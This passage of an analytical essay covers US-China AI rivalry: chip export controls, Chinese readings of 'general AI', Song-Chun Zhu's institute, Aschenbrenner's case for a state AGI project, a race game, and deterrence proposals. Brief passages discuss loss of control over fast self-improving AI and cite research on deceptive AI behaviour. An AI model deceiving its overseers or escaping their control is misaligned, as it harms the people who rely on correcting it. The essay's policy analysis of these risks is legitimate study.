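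China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in April, and the two governments spent the following months negotiating. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July that the administration had included the H20 in the magnet deal. He also said in the interview that the idea was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days before the reversal, so lobbying is a third possible explanation. Bargaining fits the timing best, but the market-share argument may have made the H20 easy to trade away, because officials who believed it would not think they were giving up much.

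People who hold the market-share view can still oppose selling chips to China. Sullivan, like Sacks, wanted the world to run on American chips, but he criticised the decision to allow H20 sales to China. He pointed out that the administration's AI Action Plan, published that same July, called for denying China high-end computing power.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. The Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review of these sales in January 2026. The market-share argument is more convincing here, because the two countries had already reached a trade truce that autumn and Beijing announced no new concession in return. But taking a quarter of the revenue doesn't obviously help Nvidia win customers from Huawei, and it suggests that Trump also saw access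 to American chips as something to charge for. The market-share argument explains the end of the diffusion rule better than bargaining with China does, while bargaining better explains the H20 reversal. Both motives, along with Nvidia's lobbying, probably contributed to the H200 decision.

### How China responded

The day after the October 2022 rules came out, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its dominance in technology. Sullivan acknowledged that Chinese officials have since called the controls containment and suppression. This complaint is about American power in general, and a government could make it without any view on AGI.

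Labenz compared the controls to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan answered that he had seen no sign that China had decided to go to war over chips. He thought Beijing largely believed its own claim that the controls were futile because China would soon make good chips itself.

China had wanted its own chip industry for decades. Chan testified that the Huawei restrictions and then the Biden controls "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". He called the result a "Manhattan Project-like program" for chips, the kind of crash programme that some Americans imagine China running for AGI. Nvidia held at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies supplied 41% of it in 2025. Chinese factories still lack the most advanced chipmaking machines, which limits how many good chips they can produce.

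Chan concluded that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. As Labenz argued, whether the near-term benefit justifies that risk depends partly on when AGI arrives. Slowing China now could matter a great deal if AGI comes within a few years, but if it is still far off in 2030, China may have had time to build the industry that the controls were supposed to hold back. Buchanan is right that the controls can be defended without appealing to AGI, but expectations about AGI still affect how worthwhile they seem.

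Beijing also copied the American method in October 2025, when it claimed control over foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese heavy rare earths, much as Washington controls foreign chips made with American technology. Froman said the United States could cut China off from current chips, while China could make future chips much harder to build.

China responded cautiously to the H20 and H200. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. Chan argues that if Beijing were sprinting towards AGI, it would have rushed to import as many H200s as possible. Instead it tried to let in some American chips while protecting demand for Chinese ones.

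This is reasonable evidence against an all-out sprint, but it doesn't settle what Chinese leaders believe about AGI. Washington had blocked the H20 and then allowed it again within three months, so even a government that expected AGI soon might hesitate to depend on American chips. In February 2026 Nvidia's finance chief said the company had yet to earn any revenue from H200 sales to China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. That August, HotHardware reported that Nvidia had assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter. Companies can be overly careful in their forecasts, but this one suggests a practical problem for the market-share argument, which only works if China is willing to buy.

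## The Politburo's 2023 sentence on general AI

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo met to discuss the economy. Its members wanted China to "attach importance to the development of general artificial intelligence", in the English wording of *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. They also asked for a good environment for innovation and attention to preventing risks. All this took up one sentence, between a passage on electric vehicles and the power grid and one on fiscal policy.

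According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, no earlier Politburo readout had promoted *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Depending on how that term is translated, China's leaders had either endorsed something like human-level AI as a national goal or told officials to support the kind of technology behind ChatGPT.

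### The translation dispute

The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* used "AGI" and described it as a more powerful version of current AI. It reported that China's leaders had "gone public with their concerns" about AGI, and its translation put "but at the same time" before the part about risk. The Chinese sentence has no "but" and uses the same verb, *zhongshi* (to attach importance to), for both developing the technology and preventing risks. So the newspaper's readers saw a warning about AGI, while CGTN's readers saw a statement of industrial policy.

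The leaders probably had the risks of chatbots in mind. Earlier that month, China's internet regulator had proposed security assessments for generative AI, partly to keep out content about subverting the regime.

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, has published both translations. William Hannas, its lead analyst and a former CIA specialist on China, and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang think the dispute is a distraction. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found that authors use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably. Authors often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term, and *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this. Hannas and Chang also note that Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for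 the same concept. They conclude that both countries are "talking the same endgame".

CSET's own translation team disagreed. In January 2025 it translated an interview with Zhu Songchun, the head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Yuan, 2025). The team explained that it chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually use the original term to mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition.

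Hannas and Chang have also changed their usage. In CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), they rejected "AGI" as ambiguous and said they neither ruled out human-level AI nor considered it especially likely. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025), they and their colleagues still avoided "AGI" and agreed that the Chinese term sometimes means general-purpose AI. Four months later, they wrote that China and the United States were in a race to build AGI.

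The term is ambiguous in Chinese as well as in translation. Yan Hongxiu, writing in Chinese about the character *tong* ("general") in the term, distinguishes AI that isn't confined to one field from AI that resembles human intelligence. Liu Yongmou finds no consistent definition and urges Chinese policymakers to be careful with promotional talk about the technology. Since Chinese scholars disagree about the term, a dictionary can't settle what the Politburo meant by it. Later usage by state media and officials is a more useful guide.

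### What state media and the industry ministry made of it

ChinaTalk published a staged debate in early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic on whether China is racing to AGI. The sceptic relies heavily on a People's Daily article that referred to the Politburo meeting and appeared a couple of months after it. The article contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. According to the sceptic, general-purpose AI here meant systems that can do many kinds of task, which were still at an early stage, not machines that could outthink people.

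This was probably the commentary of 26 June 2023 covered in The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023). The commentator expected general AI to be an important force in a new industrial revolution, and gave office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting as examples. The listed risks were online fraud and threats to intellectual property and privacy. These hopes and fears would be modest for someone who expected machines to match people soon.

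Other Chinese definitions were more ambitious. Heide noted that Economic Daily, a state newspaper, quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy and creativity go well beyond handling several tasks, though the definition doesn't require AI to match humans. On the day of the meeting, the stockbroker Zheshang Securities told clients that the term meant AGI, or machines that think like people. It then recommended watching smart cars, home appliances, elderly care and education, which shows that people can define the term ambitiously and still expect fairly ordinary things from it.

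The sceptic's best evidence is about computing power. China's industry ministry included general AI in a funding round, but the projects were to build clusters of just 1,024 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, by 2025. By then, American companies were building clusters of around 100,000. The ministry also listed general AI beside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. This is weaker evidence, because a ministry can group emerging technologies together without thinking them equally important.

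American export controls could also explain the small clusters. The sceptic answers that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but that their owners spread them over many small and underused sites. If the estimate is right, a chip shortage can't be the whole explanation. But the scattering doesn't prove a lack of belief in AGI, since many local governments and companies may each have wanted their own data centre.

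Those who think the Politburo meant AGI can cite another People's Daily article, Gao Wen's *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2025. Gao is a computer scientist who runs the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI. He wrote that AI was moving from "weak AI to strong AI", where strong AI is an older name for machines with human-like general intelligence, and called AI a commanding height in great-power competition. His article was part of a series on studying Xi's ideas, so the editors presumably checked it carefully. But he wrote nearly two years after the Politburo meeting and just after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, so his article is better evidence of what the Party's newspaper was willing to print in 2025 than of what the leadership meant in 2023.

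The Politburo most likely meant large models like the one behind ChatGPT, and their successors. Zhang (2023), a Peking University professor, had used the term that way two weeks before the meeting, when he complained that general AI needed more data and computing power than small teams could afford. A month after the meeting, Beijing's city officials wrote of "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", as quoted by Hannas and colleagues. If officials already counted large models as general AI, they weren't reserving the term for a future machine that matches people, though they weren't excluding one either.

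### Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai

Beijing's city government released two documents on general AI in the weeks after the Politburo meeting. Officials called the need for computing power "urgent". They planned to pool and subsidise capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to borrow more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. Nine founding members would supply training data. The city would also pay for research on reasoning and on AI that acts by itself.

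The safety sections were more detailed than the Politburo's phrase about risk. City officials wanted independent non-profit groups to develop tests for models and supported research on making AI follow human intentions, a central topic for safety researchers at leading Western companies. Developers of models that could sway public opinion on a large scale would have to pass a security assessment. Heide concluded that Chinese policy had clearly shifted towards the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind, and that American chip controls were already hindering it.

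By the end of June, the city had already publicised ten model applications in fields such as urban management, health care and finance, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Practical Applications of Large AI Models Launched in Beijing* (2023).

City officials had probably begun this work before the Politburo's sentence, because the month that followed was a short time in which to line up cloud providers and nine data partners. The news site Huanqiu put that spring's local AI policies in the context of a 2022 national economic conference, where leaders had called for faster development and use of AI. Beijing had also been supporting an institute with "general artificial intelligence" in its name since 2020. The Politburo's sentence most likely gave local officials political cover and a fashionable label for work they already wanted to do.

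Other places also adopted the label. Anhui, an inland province, had a plan for general AI covering 2023 to 2025. In December 2023 it co-hosted a national competition that drew more than 300 project teams, and some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. Inner Mongolia held a contest that month for more than 120 companies. In April 2025 Shanghai asked for work on five branches of general AI: embodied (AI that learns through a real or simulated body), scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired.

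From this evidence, the Jamestown Foundation concludes that AGI went from a distant prospect to an explicit policy goal. It sometimes translates the Chinese term as "general AI" but still treats the local programmes that use the term as steps towards AGI, and its conclusion depends on that reading. A subsidy for companies that move to Anhui is ordinary regional policy, whatever the technology is called. In ChinaTalk's debate, the sceptic points out that the details of the local plans still emphasise health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

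Local governments didn't need the "general AI" label to attract money either. Shenzhen planned a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) as part of a plan for AI broadly. Experts quoted by Huanqiu were already warning local governments against rushing in and duplicating one another's projects.

Shanghai's list is harder to explain as a rebranding of chatbots, because brain-inspired and embodied AI are separate lines of research from chatbots. Some of the scientists in these fields want to build a machine that thinks like a person.

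### Song-Chun Zhu's institute

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, with support from the city and from the national ministries of science and education. Its director, Zhu Songchun, is better known abroad as Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Jamestown Foundation describes the institute's task as basic research on agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. Such agents are close to the American idea of AGI, so the choice of translation matters much less here.

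Zhu thinks large language models are a dead end. Their developers train them on trillions of words for one narrow task, predicting the next word, an approach he calls "big data, small task". He wants "small data, big tasks", where an agent learns from limited experience in a physical or simulated world, as an infant does. Tong Tong, his simulated child, is an attempt at this.

In the interview, Zhu told Yuan that general AI must handle an unlimited range of tasks, identify for itself what needs doing, and base its decisions on values as well as data. His institute's Tong Test, modelled on developmental tests for infants, measures abilities and values.

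Zhu has compared China's progress with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the Moon. He says such models can't explain themselves, have no cognitive architecture, and lack causal and mathematical reasoning, though the objection about mathematics is much weaker now. Hannas and colleagues suggest that his alternative also appeals to Chinese leaders because an agent with built-in values would be easier to keep in line with the Party than a large model whose workings nobody can inspect. This is plausible, but they infer it from Zhu's arguments, and no official is on record giving it as a reason.

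Zhu also told Yuan that general AI is partly "a struggle for global confidence and for control of the narrative". He argues that Americans have spread the idea that data, computing power and chips are barriers no other country can overcome. He says this makes investors elsewhere lose confidence and sends capital to the United States, which widens the real gap. He wants China to stop chasing foreign narratives and develop general AI in its own way.

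Zhu is therefore competing to build AGI while rejecting the usual American account of how to get there. He also directs a research institute that needs funding, so his charge that company executives talk about AGI to raise money could apply to his own claim that everyone else has chosen the wrong approach.

Hannas and colleagues tried to find out how many leading Chinese scientists share his doubts. Tang Jie, who founded the language-model company Zhipu, argues that human-level AI needs models "embodied in the world". Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names large models, embodied learning and brain emulation as three possible paths. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a system from artificial neurons that fire in timed pulses, as real ones do.

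Some officials share this interest in several approaches. Beijing's May 2023 measures had a separate item on "new paths" to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired research. In March 2024 the senior science official Wu Zhaohui said that China must explore general AI "in multiple ways". Wu also took language models seriously. In a 2023 speech, excerpted in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, he suggested that ChatGPT would bring a new industrial revolution.

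Hannas and colleagues then searched for papers published since 2021, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and large language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, and highlighted 24 as examples of work on the problems that keep language models from becoming general. Some of the 24 propose alternatives, such as brain-inspired algorithms, but others look like ordinary language-model research, including a survey of hallucinations and a paper on more efficient fine-tuning.

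The study is good evidence that prominent Chinese scientists take other routes seriously. It can't show how much of China's AI research goes into them, or whether the share is larger than in the United States, because Hannas and colleagues selected examples and had no American sample for comparison. They think these routes may give China an advantage in the race to general AI, but that depends on language models running into limits that their developers can't overcome.

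### The Wuhan simulator

Wuhan, a large city in central China, has gone furthest in putting Zhu's ideas into practice. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry. In November 2022 Peking University opened an AI institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist. The institute's main project is a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society that its developers say contains millions of simulated people.

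The simulator is supposed to let officials try out a policy before they adopt it. In October 2024, when it had reached version 1.0, Zhu said it combined data on individuals, groups and public services to give early warnings. He said one use was monitoring population flows.

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), in *Wuhan's AI Development*, think the project is also a route to AGI. They say AI will gradually become more general by helping to run the city and learning from how people behave. They write of "plans for a nationwide rollout", but the evidence is thin, consisting largely of a slogan about "serving the whole country" on a local institute's website and the Chinese habit of testing projects in one place first. In their recommendations, they expect a rollout only if the project succeeds or seems promising. They also say that a national research-funding guide confirmed state backing for the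 simulator, but the passage they quote is about simulation research in general and doesn't mention Wuhan.

What they describe as already working is mostly the use of AI by businesses. By September 2024, Wuhan's AI computing centre served about 300 companies, and its users included researchers who interpret satellite images. The developers still only hope that a system will become generally intelligent by running a city. A government could also want the simulator purely to monitor people and manage crowds. Wuhan is therefore better evidence of an interest in social control than of a plan to build AGI.

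Zhu's institute is much stronger evidence of intent, because its founders made human-like intelligence its goal and the state has supported it since before the AI boom. But funding the research doesn't mean the leadership expects results soon. A government that thought AGI was only a few years away would probably put most of its chips into the approach that was working best. Spreading money over robots, brain research and large models makes more sense for a government that is patient or unsure. In early 2025, ChinaTalk found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. It said it might change its view if the government or major investors started concentrating resources on a large scale and changed their tone in public.

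## The American proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, asked for a crash programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the US atomic bomb during the Second World War. A few months later ChinaTalk looked for a similarly concentrated national effort in China and did not find one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a much longer case for a state project in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays.

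### Aschenbrenner's argument, step by step

Aschenbrenner began his argument with the speed of AI progress, calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He expected companies to build computing clusters costing a hundred billion dollars or more, and he thought better algorithms accounted for at least half of all progress.

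His second step was recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company can run enormous numbers of them at once. He expected this to produce superintelligence about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

In "The Free World Must Prevail," the chapter on China in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could bring military dominance. He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main comparison was the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence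 could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if self-improvement went quickly.

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answered that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He acknowledged that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow progress. The claim that the United States could overcome China's nuclear deterrent is the most speculative part of his argument and also the most necessary, because nobody can simply dominate a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

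Aschenbrenner concluded that superintelligence was too important for anyone but the state to manage, and that no start-up could handle it. He wrote that it would be America's "most important national defense project", as quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He therefore expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner argued that Americans should plan for an all-out Chinese effort to build AGI, though he did not claim that China was already racing. He wrote of "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest data centres faster. He thought it could also steal the algorithms, because someone could explain the essentials in a one-hour call. He predicted that American labs would leak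 key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security.

He also took loss of control seriously, and proposed a bigger lead as the solution. He argued that a country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could pause AI self-improvement for six months to check that its systems were safe. He thought a treaty would fail because either side could secretly break it and win. Once American victory was clear, Washington would offer to leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

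*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He had expected Washington to tighten security, but it loosened export controls and pursued commercial deals. The review also says that research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems weakens the case for his optimism about controlling them. The New Atlantis reports that after OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. He therefore stood to gain if investors believed his argument, though this doesn't make it wrong.

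### What the commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but added that these systems would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first standard and fail the second, which is closer to superintelligence, and the text does not make clear which one Congress was being asked to fund.

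The proposal was clearer about practical measures. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in government purchasing, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The annual report is almost 800 pages long, but it mentions AGI only where the commissioners recommend that the United States build it. They did document at length that China wants to lead in AI, describing the 2017 plan, state investment funds, a national network of data centres and the "AI+" initiative for spreading AI through industry. They also repeated the least plausible version of the AlphaGo story, which starts with Ke Jie's defeat.

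Some of the commissioners' evidence makes a Chinese sprint look less likely. They cited estimates that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and that Chinese AI companies were at least one or two years behind American ones. Chinese regulators required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to show that a chatbot's answers were politically safe. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. A country can race from behind, and being behind might even be a reason to try, but the commissioners' recommendation needed evidence of China's intentions, and they were measuring its capabilities.

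Two commissioners defended the idea in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken said he had proposed it to his colleagues because China might surprise them at any time and they shouldn't rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. When Axios asked about loss of control, he said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. This is a reasonable answer about who should own AGI, but it doesn't help if the owner can't control it. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about complacency than about weak regulation.

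It's hard to say whether Aschenbrenner influenced the commission. His essays had been out for five months, and both he and the commissioners stressed the advantages of moving first. But Kuiken did not mention him in the published interview, and a commission that had been warning about Chinese technology for years could have thought of the Manhattan Project on its own.

The recommendation had little early effect on policy. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reported that it had not yet significantly influenced military or industrial policy, and that most people in Washington still wanted to keep a general technological lead over China. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating their report among lawmakers and officials while Congress concentrated on the budget. The recommendation had more effect on rhetoric. In early 2025 ChinaTalk noted that calls for an AI Manhattan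 Project were growing louder and that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was warning of an "AI arms race".

### A game with invented numbers

A simple game shows when racing to AGI makes sense. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers to show how good each outcome is for the United States.

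| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6 | 0 |
| United States races, large prize | 10 | 2 |
| United States races, smaller prize | 5 | 2 |

With the large prize, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. If China faces the same numbers, it races too, and each country gets 2 when both could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. American officials in this position wouldn't need to know China's intentions, which may be why people who believe the winner takes all can recommend a race on so little evidence about them.

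The prize for racing alone could fall from 10 to 5 if a country that did so had an even chance of losing control of its system and ending up with nothing. Racing would still be better for the United States if China raced, but holding back would be better if China held back, so the right choice would depend on what American officials believe China will do.

Let *p* be the chance that China races. On average, racing is worth 2*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 3*p*, and holding back is worth 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 6*p*. Racing is therefore better when 5 − 3*p* is greater than 6 − 6*p*, which is true when *p* is greater than one third.

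The threshold is below a half because holding back when China races is a worse mistake than racing when China holds back. The first loses two points (0 instead of 2), and the second loses one (5 instead of 6). If the payoff for racing alone fell further, to 4, both mistakes would lose two points, and racing would be the better choice only if China was more likely than not to race.

With the smaller prize, overestimating the chance that China races can lead the United States to race when it would do better to hold back. Suppose the real chance is 20%, but American officials think it is 50%. They will race, because they expect 3.5 from racing and 3 from holding back. At the true 20%, racing is worth 4.4 and holding back 4.8, so the direct loss is only 0.4. The loss becomes much larger if Chinese officials notice the American project and start their own, because each country then gets 2. The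 Americans who predicted a Chinese race would also seem to have been right.

Trusting too much also lowers the expected payoff. If American officials think the chance is 20% when it is really 80%, they hold back and can expect only 1.2, when they could have expected 2.6 from racing.

Real governments have more choices than the game allows. They can race a little, watch each other and change course. Private companies also do most of the building, and the threshold depends on the invented numbers. The game therefore doesn't show whether a country should race, but it separates two disagreements that people often mix up, one about how much the first country to build AGI would gain and the other about how likely China is to try.

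### Is the race mostly an American story?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is about the second of these. In his 2026 book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", and in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article he wrote with Kristy Loke in The Wire China, he argues that the race is largely an American story. The article calls it "a powerful, yet misleading narrative". On this account, American companies are pursuing superintelligence, while China's AI strategy prioritizes long-term development.

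The story of a race with China is useful to companies. The commission's plan would have given leading AI and cloud companies multiyear government contracts. ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI as claiming that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military.

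*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI will eventually let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, as the winner-take-all claim holds. Someone could therefore accept his account of China today and still worry about who develops AGI first.

Defenders of the race can also say that a company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false. The heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI, so the ambition isn't only American. Another difficulty is that Ó hÉigeartaigh himself warned in 2018, with Stephen Cave, that talk of a race could start one. If they were right, evidence that China wasn't racing in 2024 goes out of date quickly, because Chinese officials have since heard an American commission call for a Manhattan Project.

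### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing is a mistake even under the assumptions behind the race. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that governments know this, and that governments care most about survival.

Under those assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hoping the war would stay limited. The United States would avoid this danger in only three cases. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing. It might not find out about the project, which is unlikely given the size of the data centres. Or it might believe it could still win, in which case the United States might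 lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

If the project survived, its builders would have to control the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that gradual improvement would let other countries keep up, so a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast. Loss of control is also most likely, at least in theory, when AI improves that fast. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the country that made it.

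If the system could be controlled, the people in charge of it would gain enormous power at home, and a fast, secret project would give voters little say in how they used it. Aschenbrenner made a similar point about dictators, who could replace soldiers and police with robots that never rebel. He worried mainly about this happening in China, while Katzke and Futerman think this kind of power could also end American democracy.

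They conclude that governments face what they call a trust dilemma, which resembles the game with the smaller prize. Each government would prefer that both hold back, and will race only if it expects the other to. As a solution, they propose ways for each side to verify that the other isn't running a superintelligence project. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

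The proposal looks weakest on verification. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because the project would be separate from the rest of the economy. But the leading American systems come from companies that sell them to the public, and the commission's plan relied on the same companies. If self-improvement began inside a commercial lab, inspectors would have to tell an ordinary training run from a forbidden one in the same building.

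Aschenbrenner agrees with part of this argument. He wrote in Situational Awareness that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", at least at first, and he wanted a deal with China partly to prevent last-ditch attacks on Western projects. His main disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is about timing. He wants to win first and negotiate afterwards, while they think the attempt to win would provoke the attack. If they are right about how governments would react, his plan is most dangerous just before the deal, when China can see that it is losing but can still do something about it.

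### Deterrence, and the other races

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to deter a race without relying on trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Schmidt is a former Google chief executive who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. They called their doctrine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to get sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on its data centres. The three men thought a Manhattan Project would invite this response.

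Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that superintelligence would bring dominance. They write, in a line quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that its sole owner might be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". But they argue that rivals would not let anyone become the sole owner. In the game, a credible threat of sabotage lowers the prize for racing alone, even between governments that don't trust each other at all.

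Their critics question whether the threat would work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites two of them, the strategist Michael Mazarr and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who tried to identify what would have to change for the doctrine to meet the conditions for deterrence. Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to tell that an attack has happened. Governments would find it much harder to tell when a rival's AI research had become a bid for dominance, and one that guessed wrong might bomb a data centre that was only running chatbots. The threat could also fail if self-improvement moved faster than spies could report it.

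Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Jim Mitre of the think tank RAND argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that AGI is not the only contest. They count five races. The United States narrowly leads the first, to build the best models, though the best Chinese models are only months behind. Its position is weaker in the races to use AI in the armed forces and in the economy, especially in manufacturing, where China installs more industrial robots than any other country. The fourth race is to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both countries should try to avoid.

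Like Aschenbrenner, they want Washington to keep its export controls and improve security at AI labs. But they also want tax credits for industrial AI, retraining for workers who lose their jobs, and limited cooperation with China, starting with shared information about AI accidents. This agenda makes good sense if several countries end up with similar models, because the advantage then goes to whoever uses them best.

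Aschenbrenner could reply that the other races won't matter if the first one is decisive, since a country with superintelligence could soon overtake its rivals in factories and weapons too. Kahl and Mitre say only that the first-mover advantage "may not prove decisive", so they haven't ruled this out. But a short American lead is also a problem for his plan, because he wanted a lead of about two years so that the United States would have time to slow down for safety. If Chinese models are only months behind, a Manhattan Project would have to create that lead before the United States could slow down.

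### The best case for racing

Most of these objections depend on a judgement about what China is doing now. Kuiken's point about surprise is hard to answer because a government can hide its intentions and change them quickly. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has said that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the believer dismisses this as diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming Washington. Statements by Chinese officials cannot settle that argument, since a government racing in secret would say the same thing.

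China has also run a secret national programme of this kind before. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited Project 596, which produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964, when the country was very poor. Aschenbrenner compared China to Google, which seemed far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out and was a serious competitor a year and a half later. In the game with the smaller prize, the chance that China races might rise from below one third this year to above one third next year.

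An AGI project would be harder to hide than an intention to start one, however, because it would probably need very large data centres, a great deal of electricity and most of a country's best chips. One sign would be the Chinese government gathering chips that are now spread over many small sites. If Chinese spies instead copied a finished American model, as Aschenbrenner feared, they would leave fewer traces, and the first visible sign might come quite late.

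The harm from a late warning depends on how fast AI can improve itself. If progress is gradual, the United States can wait until it sees a Chinese project and then respond. If a lead of a few months is decisive, waiting could leave the United States unable to catch up, and the case for racing now is much stronger. By itself, uncertainty about China is a better reason to prepare for a race than to start one. Better security at American labs, closer monitoring of Chinese data centres and the chip controls would all help the United States prepare.

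## DeepSeek and the AGI ambitions of Chinese companies

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that few Americans had heard of, released R1, a free-to-download AI model that reasons at length before it answers. A week later technology shares fell around the world, because DeepSeek seemed able to compete with the leading American companies at a fraction of their cost. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* puts the loss at $1 trillion.

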